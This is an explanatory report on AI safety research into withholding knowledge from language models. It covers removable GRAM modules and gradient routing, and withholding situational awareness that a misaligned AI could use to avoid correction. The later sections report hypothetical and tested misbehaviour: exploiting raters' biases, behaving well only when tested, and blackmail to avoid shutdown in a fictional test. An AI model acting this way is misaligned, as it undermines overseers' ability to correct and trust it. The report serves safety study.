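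The labels don't have to cover all the relevant text. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and routed only the word "California", so that what the model learned from it went into just one of the numbers that each layer passes on. That number was also closely tied to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption. They think the reserved weights become useful for related text, so the model uses them there too, which leaves fewer errors for the other weights to learn from.

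Absorption gives gradient routing an advantage over filtering when a developer can't find all the unwanted text. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of stories about trees and forests from a small model trained on children's stories. When they had labelled only some of those stories, deleting the reserved neurons removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When they had labelled all of them, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain on the removed topic. After accounting for the general damage, the model trained with gradient routing was no harder to retrain than the one treated with RMU.

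Cloud and colleagues also tried a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of virology papers. After some repair training on ordinary text, they tried to restore the virology knowledge by retraining the model on two papers. Its loss was then higher than before the deletion, by 0.18 on virology papers and 0.03 on ordinary text. The model had therefore lost some of its virology knowledge, but the difference is modest, and retraining on two papers is a weak attempt to recover it.

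### Coping with mislabelled text

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed the technique further, mainly to deal with mislabelled text. Their version, selective gradient masking, reserves some neurons and a small share of the attention part in every layer for the unwanted subject. It treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Weights the model uses | Weights that training changes |
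|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as general | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero to remove the knowledge stored in them. The model loses little else because it has already trained on general text without those weights.

To measure how much knowledge gets past the labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removed the Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had read all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. They call the ratio of these numbers leakage:

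965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 = 0.7%

If a filter missed the same text, leakage would be 100%, because the model would learn from all of it as usual. Leakage also fell as the models grew, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

Spanish is much easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from medicine. A test on English Wikipedia is more realistic, because an automatic classifier chose the biology articles and much of the biology in other articles stayed unlabelled. Selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering out biology articles did, and more than a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. It also preserved knowledge of those other subjects better than the strict filter did.

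Restoring the biology knowledge took 350 fine-tuning steps, the same as with the strict filter, compared with 50 after RMU. The method also made the model slightly weaker, roughly as if it had been trained 5% less.

### How GRAM trains a model

Shilov and colleagues get two versions of a model, one with a subject and one without it. GRAM extends the idea to several subjects:

1. Before training, the developer chooses the sensitive fields and collects labelled text for each. The developer then adds a small group of neurons for each field to every layer. A field's groups across all the layers form its module, and the rest of the network is the core.
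2. On general text, the core makes the predictions and learns from them. Some of the time, the developer also switches on one module at random, which learns too. This teaches the core to work whether or not a module is present.
3. On virology text, the core and the virology module make the predictions together. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns from it only some of the time. The other modules stay off.
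4. At deployment, the developer deletes the modules that a particular group of users shouldn't have.

With four modules, the feed-forward part of each layer computes

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + m₃ × module₃(x) + m₄ × module₄(x)

where x is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if the developer keeps that module and 0 if not.

### Measuring knowledge in training time

Roland and colleagues test what a model knows about a field by how well it predicts texts from that field. They compare it with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the text, and express the result as a compute ratio:

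compute ratio = steps the baseline needed to predict the texts equally well ÷ steps in the baseline's whole training run

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. If a GRAM model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 5,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.5. A developer wants a ratio near 1 for general text and the fields the model should keep, and a low ratio for the fields it should lose.

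A ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean the model has lost half its knowledge of virology, because models learn fastest at the beginning and the baseline is already fairly good halfway through training. If the baseline's loss is proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −0.1, for example, its loss at the halfway point is only 7% higher than its final loss (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07). Also, much of a virology paper is ordinary English, which any version of the model can predict.

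Freezing the core more often removes more of the targeted knowledge but also weakens everything the developer wants to keep, so GRAM lets the core learn from some sensitive text. In the main experiments, GRAM froze the core's general weights only about half the time, although Anthropic's summary describes them as frozen while the model learns virology. In a trial on children's stories, freezing them every time gave ratios of 0.90 for general stories, 0.88 for the topics to keep and 0.69 for the topics to remove. With no freezing, the ratios were 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89.

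### Filtering, adapters and unlearning compared

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, which needs a separate training run for each version of the model. They also tried LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to add knowledge to a trained model. The developer trains a core on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a small adapter on each sensitive field. An adapter changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two much thinner matrices:

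W′ = W + BA

In one of the models tested, W has 6,400 rows and 1,600 columns, or about 10.2 million weights. B has 6,400 rows and 128 columns, and A has 128 rows and 1,600 columns, so together they have about 1 million weights, a tenth as many as W. To remove the field, the developer leaves out BA.

The remaining method was MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens when the text is about an unwanted subject.

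The smallest experiment used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics, such as alien encounters, their own modules and treated the other 44 as general text. These are the average compute ratios for models with about 26 million weights:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
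|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM almost matched filtering in every column. LoRA's lower ratios for the removed topics are less impressive than they look, because its core was also worse at general stories. Fine-tuning almost completely restored the topics MaxEnt had removed, as expected of a method that only suppresses knowledge.

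The model's stories show the difference more vividly. Roland and colleagues gave it an opening in which a boy called Samuel wakes to a whirring sound outside his house. When the alien module was on, the model wrote that Samuel finds a small alien in his yard, and when the module was deleted, it wrote that he finds tiny robots working in the fields. The second story is still coherent but no longer involves aliens.

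DEMix, an older design with separate modules but no shared core, scored only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep. Each DEMix module had to learn basic English from its own small share of the text, whereas GRAM's modules can rely on the shared core for that.

The next experiment used models with 800 million weights and a more realistic set of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for specialist or private code. Each field had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. The general text included research papers in the same format as the virology papers, so that any measured benefit of the virology module wouldn't come from learning that format.

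GRAM, LoRA and filtering again gave similar results before and after fine-tuning, while fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal. The attacker in this test had about half a million tokens from each removed field and could train on them up to 200 times. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect that someone with far more text could partly restore the knowledge, as they could with a filtered model.

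So LoRA is a serious competitor to GRAM for removing a few fields. It also lets a developer train a new adapter after the core is finished, whereas GRAM's modules have to be there from the start. But the test favoured LoRA, because adapters may lack the capacity to learn a field from much more text than the test used. Roland and colleagues also built GRAM's modules as adapters and got much the same results, which suggests that the training procedure matters more than the form of the module.

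### What happens as models grow

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the training text in proportion. They tested the version that keeps virology and loses the other three fields. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. Larger models had lower compute ratios on the removed fields and recovered less through fine-tuning.

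Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve in any field mostly by learning general features of language, which a model without the module also learns. Larger models learn more that is specific to the field, so removing the module takes away more of what they know. The trend is encouraging, but the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. The 5-billion-weight GRAM model also kept more knowledge of virology than they intended, because they had changed part of the training procedure without adjusting another setting to match.

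The ratios also compare each model with a baseline of its own size, and larger baselines know more. Roland and colleagues acknowledge in their post on Anthropic's research blog that the larger models were still better in absolute terms at the fields removed from them. A large model without its cybersecurity module may therefore predict cybersecurity papers better than a small model that has one. The absolute level matters more for safety, because an attacker cares how much the model helps, not how it compares with a version they can't use.

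### Sixteen versions from one model

Each of the four modules can be on or off, so a single GRAM model has 2⁴, or 16, possible configurations. One customer could have virology alone and another both nuclear physics and cybersecurity. A developer would have to train 16 models to produce all 16 configurations by filtering. Ten modules would give 1,024 configurations.

GRAM never had all its modules on at once during training, so it wasn't obvious that they would work together. Roland and colleagues compared a model with only its virology module to one with all four modules, and the two predicted virology equally well. LoRA got worse in every field when they added all four adapters together. They don't yet know why GRAM combines its modules better. They tested each field separately, so it is still unclear whether the model can solve a problem that needs knowledge from two modules.

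GRAM can work with more modules, at least on simple text. With 20 story topics instead of four, the model still did about as well on general stories and on the topics it kept, though removal became slightly less thorough. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), which appeared at about the same time, goes further by isolating a large number of individual facts, but does so at only one model size.

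The modules make the model somewhat larger. In the 800-million-weight model, each of the four modules was a tenth as wide as the core's feed-forward part, so together they added 40% to that part.

### Half the labels missing

In most of these experiments every text had a correct label, but no developer could label billions of web pages without error. Roland and colleagues therefore removed the labels from half the text and trained models with 400 million weights. For filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabelled text as general, so the core learned whatever virology was in it. For GRAM, they switched on the core and all four modules and trained them all on the unlabelled text.

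With all its modules deleted, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 for the sensitive fields, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Absorption is the likely explanation, because the virology module had already specialised through the labelled text and so took in most of the unlabelled virology too. On general text, GRAM's ratio was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

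This is GRAM's most useful result because it addresses filtering's main practical weakness. O'Brien and colleagues had to discard a lot of harmless text to catch nearly all the hazardous documents. If absorption works at scale, a developer could label only the clear cases and keep the doubtful documents in the training data.

However, Roland and colleagues removed the labels at random, and real classifiers make systematic mistakes. A classifier might correctly label nearly all virology papers but miss hobbyists' forum posts about growing microbes at home. The module would then have no labelled examples like those posts, and the core might learn from the posts instead. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as an open question. They also tested only the version with every module deleted, so the result doesn't show how well a module trained on half the labels would work for a laboratory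 that needs it.

### From predicting text to a working assistant

The GRAM models only continue text. Nobody has yet fine-tuned one to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and that training could weaken the separation between the core and the modules. For example, if a developer trained the model to answer biology questions with the virology module switched on, the core might learn some virology from the answers.

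Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that adding it would take significant effort and complicate training.

Roland and colleagues also haven't shown that deleting a module stops the model from doing anything dangerous, because they measured only how well it predicts text. The problem is clearest with the cybersecurity module, which learned from research papers, while the core learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Deleting the module should make the model worse at predicting a paper about encryption, but finding a flaw in a program also depends on knowledge of how programs work, which stays in the core.

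Dangers discovered after training are another difficulty. If a developer learns that a branch of chemistry is riskier than expected, there is no module to delete, so the developer would have to train a new model or fall back on unlearning.

### Deciding who gets a module

Companies that vet their customers usually have to choose between whole models, so trusted customers get every capability and everyone else gets a weaker model. Modules would let companies apply the security principle of least privilege, which means giving people only the permissions their work requires. A virology laboratory would get virology but not advanced cybersecurity. If the laboratory turned out to be a front, or someone stole its password, the company would have exposed only one of the four fields.

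Roland and colleagues write about trust and legitimate need but don't say who should judge them. If nobody else does, the company that sells the model will decide. It knows its customers and can cut off access quickly, but it may have little idea whether a research project is sound. It also has commercial reasons to favour large customers, and it could refuse a module to researchers who compete with it or criticise it.

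An outside body would be a better judge where a suitable one exists. Many countries already license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and a company could require such a licence for the virology module. Cybersecurity has no comparable system, so the company would have to rely more on its own judgement.

Access to a module can also be partial. As Roland and colleagues raised m for one module from 0 to 1, the model's performance in that field rose smoothly while its general performance stayed the same. A company could in principle give students a weaker version of the virology module. But lowering m weakens the model across the whole field, so students would lose access to some harmless knowledge and might keep access to some dangerous knowledge.

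Cloud and colleagues suggest also monitoring a reserved part of the network to detect when the model relies on it. If the virology module became strongly active during a conversation about cooking, the company could stop the answer or ask the user for authorisation. Such monitoring could also help with trusted customers, whose version still contains the dangerous knowledge and so still needs refusals and filters.

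### If a module leaks

Each module in the 5-billion-weight GRAM model has only about 351 million weights. At two bytes per weight, a module takes up roughly 0.7 gigabytes, so an employee could carry one out of the building on a memory stick.

A stolen module is probably useless without the core it was trained with, because it processes that core's activations. If the company keeps the core on its own servers, a thief has to steal both, so the modules add little to the existing risk that someone steals the whole model.

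The danger is much greater if the company has published the core as an open-weight model. Anyone who obtained the module could then put it back and share the complete model, and the company couldn't recall either part. After releasing the core, the company would have to protect the modules for as long as the knowledge in them remains dangerous. It could instead destroy the modules before the release, but then the vetted laboratory wouldn't get its version.

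Some people still hope to use the method on open-weight models. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the American government not to restrict such models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, didn't sign, but he wrote that he opposed a ban and wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He named modular training as one of the methods that might make open-weight models safer. Anthropic helped produce the research on it, so his endorsement isn't independent, but the suggestion is reasonable. A core released without its modules should resist fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model, and better than one that has only gone through unlearning.

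### Models that keep learning

A reader of Roland and colleagues' LessWrong post asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can learn continually and work out missing knowledge. The reply was that the same question applies to filtering and that both would still help. If someone gives a model a large amount of virology to read so that it can derive instructions for a weapon, the company running the model can see the material and intervene. Processing millions of tokens of virology also costs the attacker more than asking a model that already knows the subject.

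The reply deliberately covers only material that a user puts in the prompt, and for that material it is convincing when companies run the models themselves. It is weaker for a model that changes its own weights as it works. Such a model could learn virology from one user's documents and store it in the core, where every later user could reach it. To prevent this, the company would have to label new material as it came in and route what the model learned from it into modules too. Apart from their simulated attacks, Roland and colleagues tested only models whose training had ended.

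With an open-weight model, nobody monitors the text a user gives it. The extra work of training the missing knowledge back into the core is also a poor deterrent, because one person can do it once and publish the result for everyone else.

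## Withholding knowledge that a misaligned AI could use

Filters and removable modules keep dangerous knowledge from people who might misuse it. Some researchers also worry that a misaligned AI, meaning one with aims its developers didn't intend, could use knowledge of its own training and deployment to avoid correction. Withholding that knowledge might make the AI easier to control even if its aims stayed the same.

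### Situational awareness

Researchers call this kind of knowledge, together with the ability to act on it, situational awareness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides it into three parts: knowledge of what the system is, recognition of its current circumstances (such as whether it is being tested or in real use), and the ability to act sensibly on both. In one test, researchers tell a model to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. A model that answers in German has applied a fact about AIs to itself.

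A model can know a lot about AI in general without applying that knowledge to its own situation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) explains that a model may know how researchers evaluate language models but be unable to use this to behave differently when someone is evaluating it.

Barez and colleagues describe how a misaligned model could use such knowledge to exploit the biases of the people who score its answers. If it knew that they favoured long answers, for instance, it could pad its replies instead of improving them.

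### Roger's argument

In 2024 Fabien Roger, who developed the retraining test with Deeb, argued for removing knowledge of this kind. His case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some knowledge would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take control away from people.
2. Some of that knowledge is hard to rediscover from scratch.
3. A developer can test whether a model still has it.
4. Removing it would therefore lower the risk of a takeover.

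Withholding knowledge from an AI doesn't require finding out what the AI wants. This is an advantage because it is much easier to check whether a model can state a fact than whether it has good intentions.

The second premise covers both knowledge that an AI could work out by reasoning and knowledge that it probably couldn't. A new employee can guess that outside accountants check her company's books, because most companies arrange this, but not that they come on the second Tuesday in March. Roger expects that early powerful AIs would find some knowledge, like the date of the accountants' visit, very hard to recover even if they could reason at length unobserved. They could probably work out other things with enough time to think, but current models do much of their long reasoning in writing, so a developer who reads it has a chance to notice them doing so.

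Barez and colleagues suggest that changing what a model knows about its situation could also reveal hidden misbehaviour. A model might behave well only because it has concluded that it is being tested. If a developer removes the knowledge behind that conclusion and the model starts to misbehave, the developer has found, before release, a problem that ordinary testing missed.

They propose this without testing it. In the closest trial, Wang and colleagues gave a model a false belief about code reviewers, but that model was following an instruction to deceive. A model might also behave worse after an erasure only because the erasure damaged it. To rule this out, the developer could erase the same amount of unrelated knowledge from a second copy and compare the two. Erasure would at least avoid some of the damage to trust that planted falsehoods could cause.

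### What a model can work out for itself

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can recover a fact that never appears explicitly in its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". One example gave the distance from Sydney to City 50337 as 16,900 km, which puts the place somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third is enough to choose between them. Each training example gave only a small part of this evidence, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the place being located.

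The fine-tuned model could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food without writing out any reasoning, but not reliably. In another task, it failed to learn some of the mathematical functions that its examples implied. The model had seen about 5,000 examples for each place, which is probably far more evidence than ordinary text contains about an obscure fact. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks both models were given.

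Other researchers got weaker results at the time. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reports that every model tested was poor at combining facts from its training to infer new ones, even when the related facts had appeared next to each other.

Both studies used models that are now old. *Think Fast* (2026) measured how much 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, could do without writing out their reasoning. The length of task that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every 373 days. At that rate, it grows almost eightfold in three years. This weakens Roger's reply about knowledge that takes time to rediscover, because a model that can do more of the work without writing it out leaves its developer less reasoning to read. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still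 an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text that has passed a filter.

A model also gets information about itself from sources that filtering web text would not affect. Developers train chatbots to introduce themselves as AI assistants. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models can describe the behaviour they are learning in training. A model can infer its situation from the prompt as well. When someone asked Claude 3 Opus to describe its circumstances, it correctly inferred that it was in a study of AI self-awareness, even though the prompt had not mentioned the study.

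It therefore seems hopeless to hide from a capable model that it is an AI and that people test it. Roger's second premise is much more plausible for arbitrary details, such as how one developer runs its tests. Even for these details, he warns that it may be hard to filter out enough text to stop a large model from guessing the missing facts without making it worse at related tasks. Experiments on smaller models only partly show how well such a filter would work on a large one.

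### What it can look up

A model that can search the web can look up published information instead of inferring it. Details that a developer has kept private probably weren't in the training data, so there was nothing to remove. Withholding public knowledge therefore helps mainly with models that don't have unrestricted access to the web.

Many of the most useful jobs for an AI require access to information. A model that helps to run an AI company's computers, for example, may have to read internal documents about how the company trains and tests its models. The company could limit which documents each copy of the model can open and record the ones it does open. Withholding knowledge would then still be of some use, because the model would have to look the information up and so leave a trace, but only if someone checked the record.

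### Whether its absence can be tested

An ordinary exam is a poor way to check whether knowledge has been removed from a misaligned AI, because the AI could give wrong answers on purpose. Roger thinks the retraining test should handle this fairly well, because training the model to answer questions about some of the removed facts should also make it try to answer questions about the others.

The test works only for unrelated facts, such as a list of names and dates. It doesn't work for general knowledge of AI training, because anyone who understands part of it can infer much of the rest. So the third premise holds for about the same details as the second. Roger suggests the approach could extend to most skills, since writing Python, for instance, requires knowing its syntax. But skills are much harder to check with this test.

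The methods that Deeb and Roger tested mostly failed to remove facts learned in pretraining, so a developer who wanted to follow Roger's advice would for now do better to keep the text out of training.

### Models that help with safety research

*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a forum post, proposes leaving out the main AI safety forums and published machine learning papers. Its author guesses that this would remove about 80% of the worrying material. A reader replied that dropping whole sites was too crude, and that a language model could pick out text on a few narrow topics instead.

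The most serious objection is that many researchers want AI to help with safety research, and a model that has read nothing about the subject would be a poor assistant. The post proposes training the model without this material, checking that it is safe, and only then fine-tuning it on safety research under close supervision. The developer would still withhold some details from this assistant, such as the exact tests it plans to use.

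The order is sensible, but it relies on the check in the middle. If a misaligned model passes that check, the developer then teaches it the withheld knowledge. Roger's idea of keeping several versions reduces the danger. The copy that helps with safety research could have the knowledge, while copies that write ordinary software or manage servers could do without it. Removable modules like those in GRAM would suit this arrangement, though nobody has shown that they work for this kind of knowledge.

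An assistant for safety research might also work out the missing details, since that is close to what its job requires. Roger accepts that some abilities can't be removed and that their number will grow as AIs become more powerful. He doesn't expect the approach to reduce the risk from radically superintelligent systems. He thinks it could help when AIs first become both very useful and very dangerous, especially if developers still build them much as they do today.

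### Adding and removing text about AI

There is also a worry that a model learns how to behave from what it reads about AIs. If most of the AIs in its training text deceive people or seize power, it may do the same when someone tells it that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens:

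- The first model was the unfiltered one from O'Brien and colleagues' work on hazardous biology.
- For the second, a word filter took out most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main part of training.
- The third got all the ordinary text, plus invented documents about AIs that behave badly.
- The fourth got all the ordinary text, plus invented documents about AIs that face the same temptations and behave well.

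The invented documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and made up about 1% of the training text. Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. They had based the invented documents on 2,671 of these scenarios and kept the other 1,503 separate. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any training as an assistant:

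| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered misaligned choices by 36 percentage points on the first set, while filtering lowered them by 14. The separate scenarios gave a similar result. A model with both changes did about as well as one with only the added documents. After all the models had received the same assistant training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the fourth model still chose the misaligned option less often than the unfiltered one (9% of the time, compared with 34%).

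A model that picked at random would score 50%, which makes the starting figure of 45% less alarming. These small models may have had little preference either way until the documents gave them one. Choosing between two written options is also very different from carrying out a deception.

The filter slightly lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability, from 49% to 48%. This partly answers the worry that such a filter would make a model less capable, although none of the tests measured how well the model could help with AI research.

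Tice and colleagues measured what the models chose to do, so their experiment does not test Roger's argument, which is about what a model could do if its choices were bad. Tice and colleagues think filtering may still be worthwhile for detailed technical texts that could help a model tell when people are observing its reasoning.

### Whether the added text has a lasting effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a larger model, similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, on some of the same documents. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs and another on the same amount about badly behaved ones, while a third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and programming problems. They still differed in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, though by less. On more realistic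 tests, in which the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

In conversation, both sets of documents sometimes led to better behaviour than no documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about the subject may matter more than whether the AIs in the documents behave well.

Anthropic had more success with different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used texts about the principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to follow, and stories of admirable AIs. In a fictional test where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good answers. But this was an easier test than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's did not include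 safety training.

The added text may work partly by changing what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues trained two models on documents that discussed different statements of intended values, then gave both models the same fine-tuning. The difference in documents led the models to different values.

This influence can be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a job in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules and ignore cost. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when they replaced 164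 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter.

The result comes mainly from one invented job, most versions of the model were trained only once, and Baines and colleagues say AI companies may have better methods. But the altered model could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change. When added documents fail in this way, the model keeps all its knowledge but has different motives. Withholding a fact still protects against a model with bad motives, provided the model can't work the fact out or look it up.
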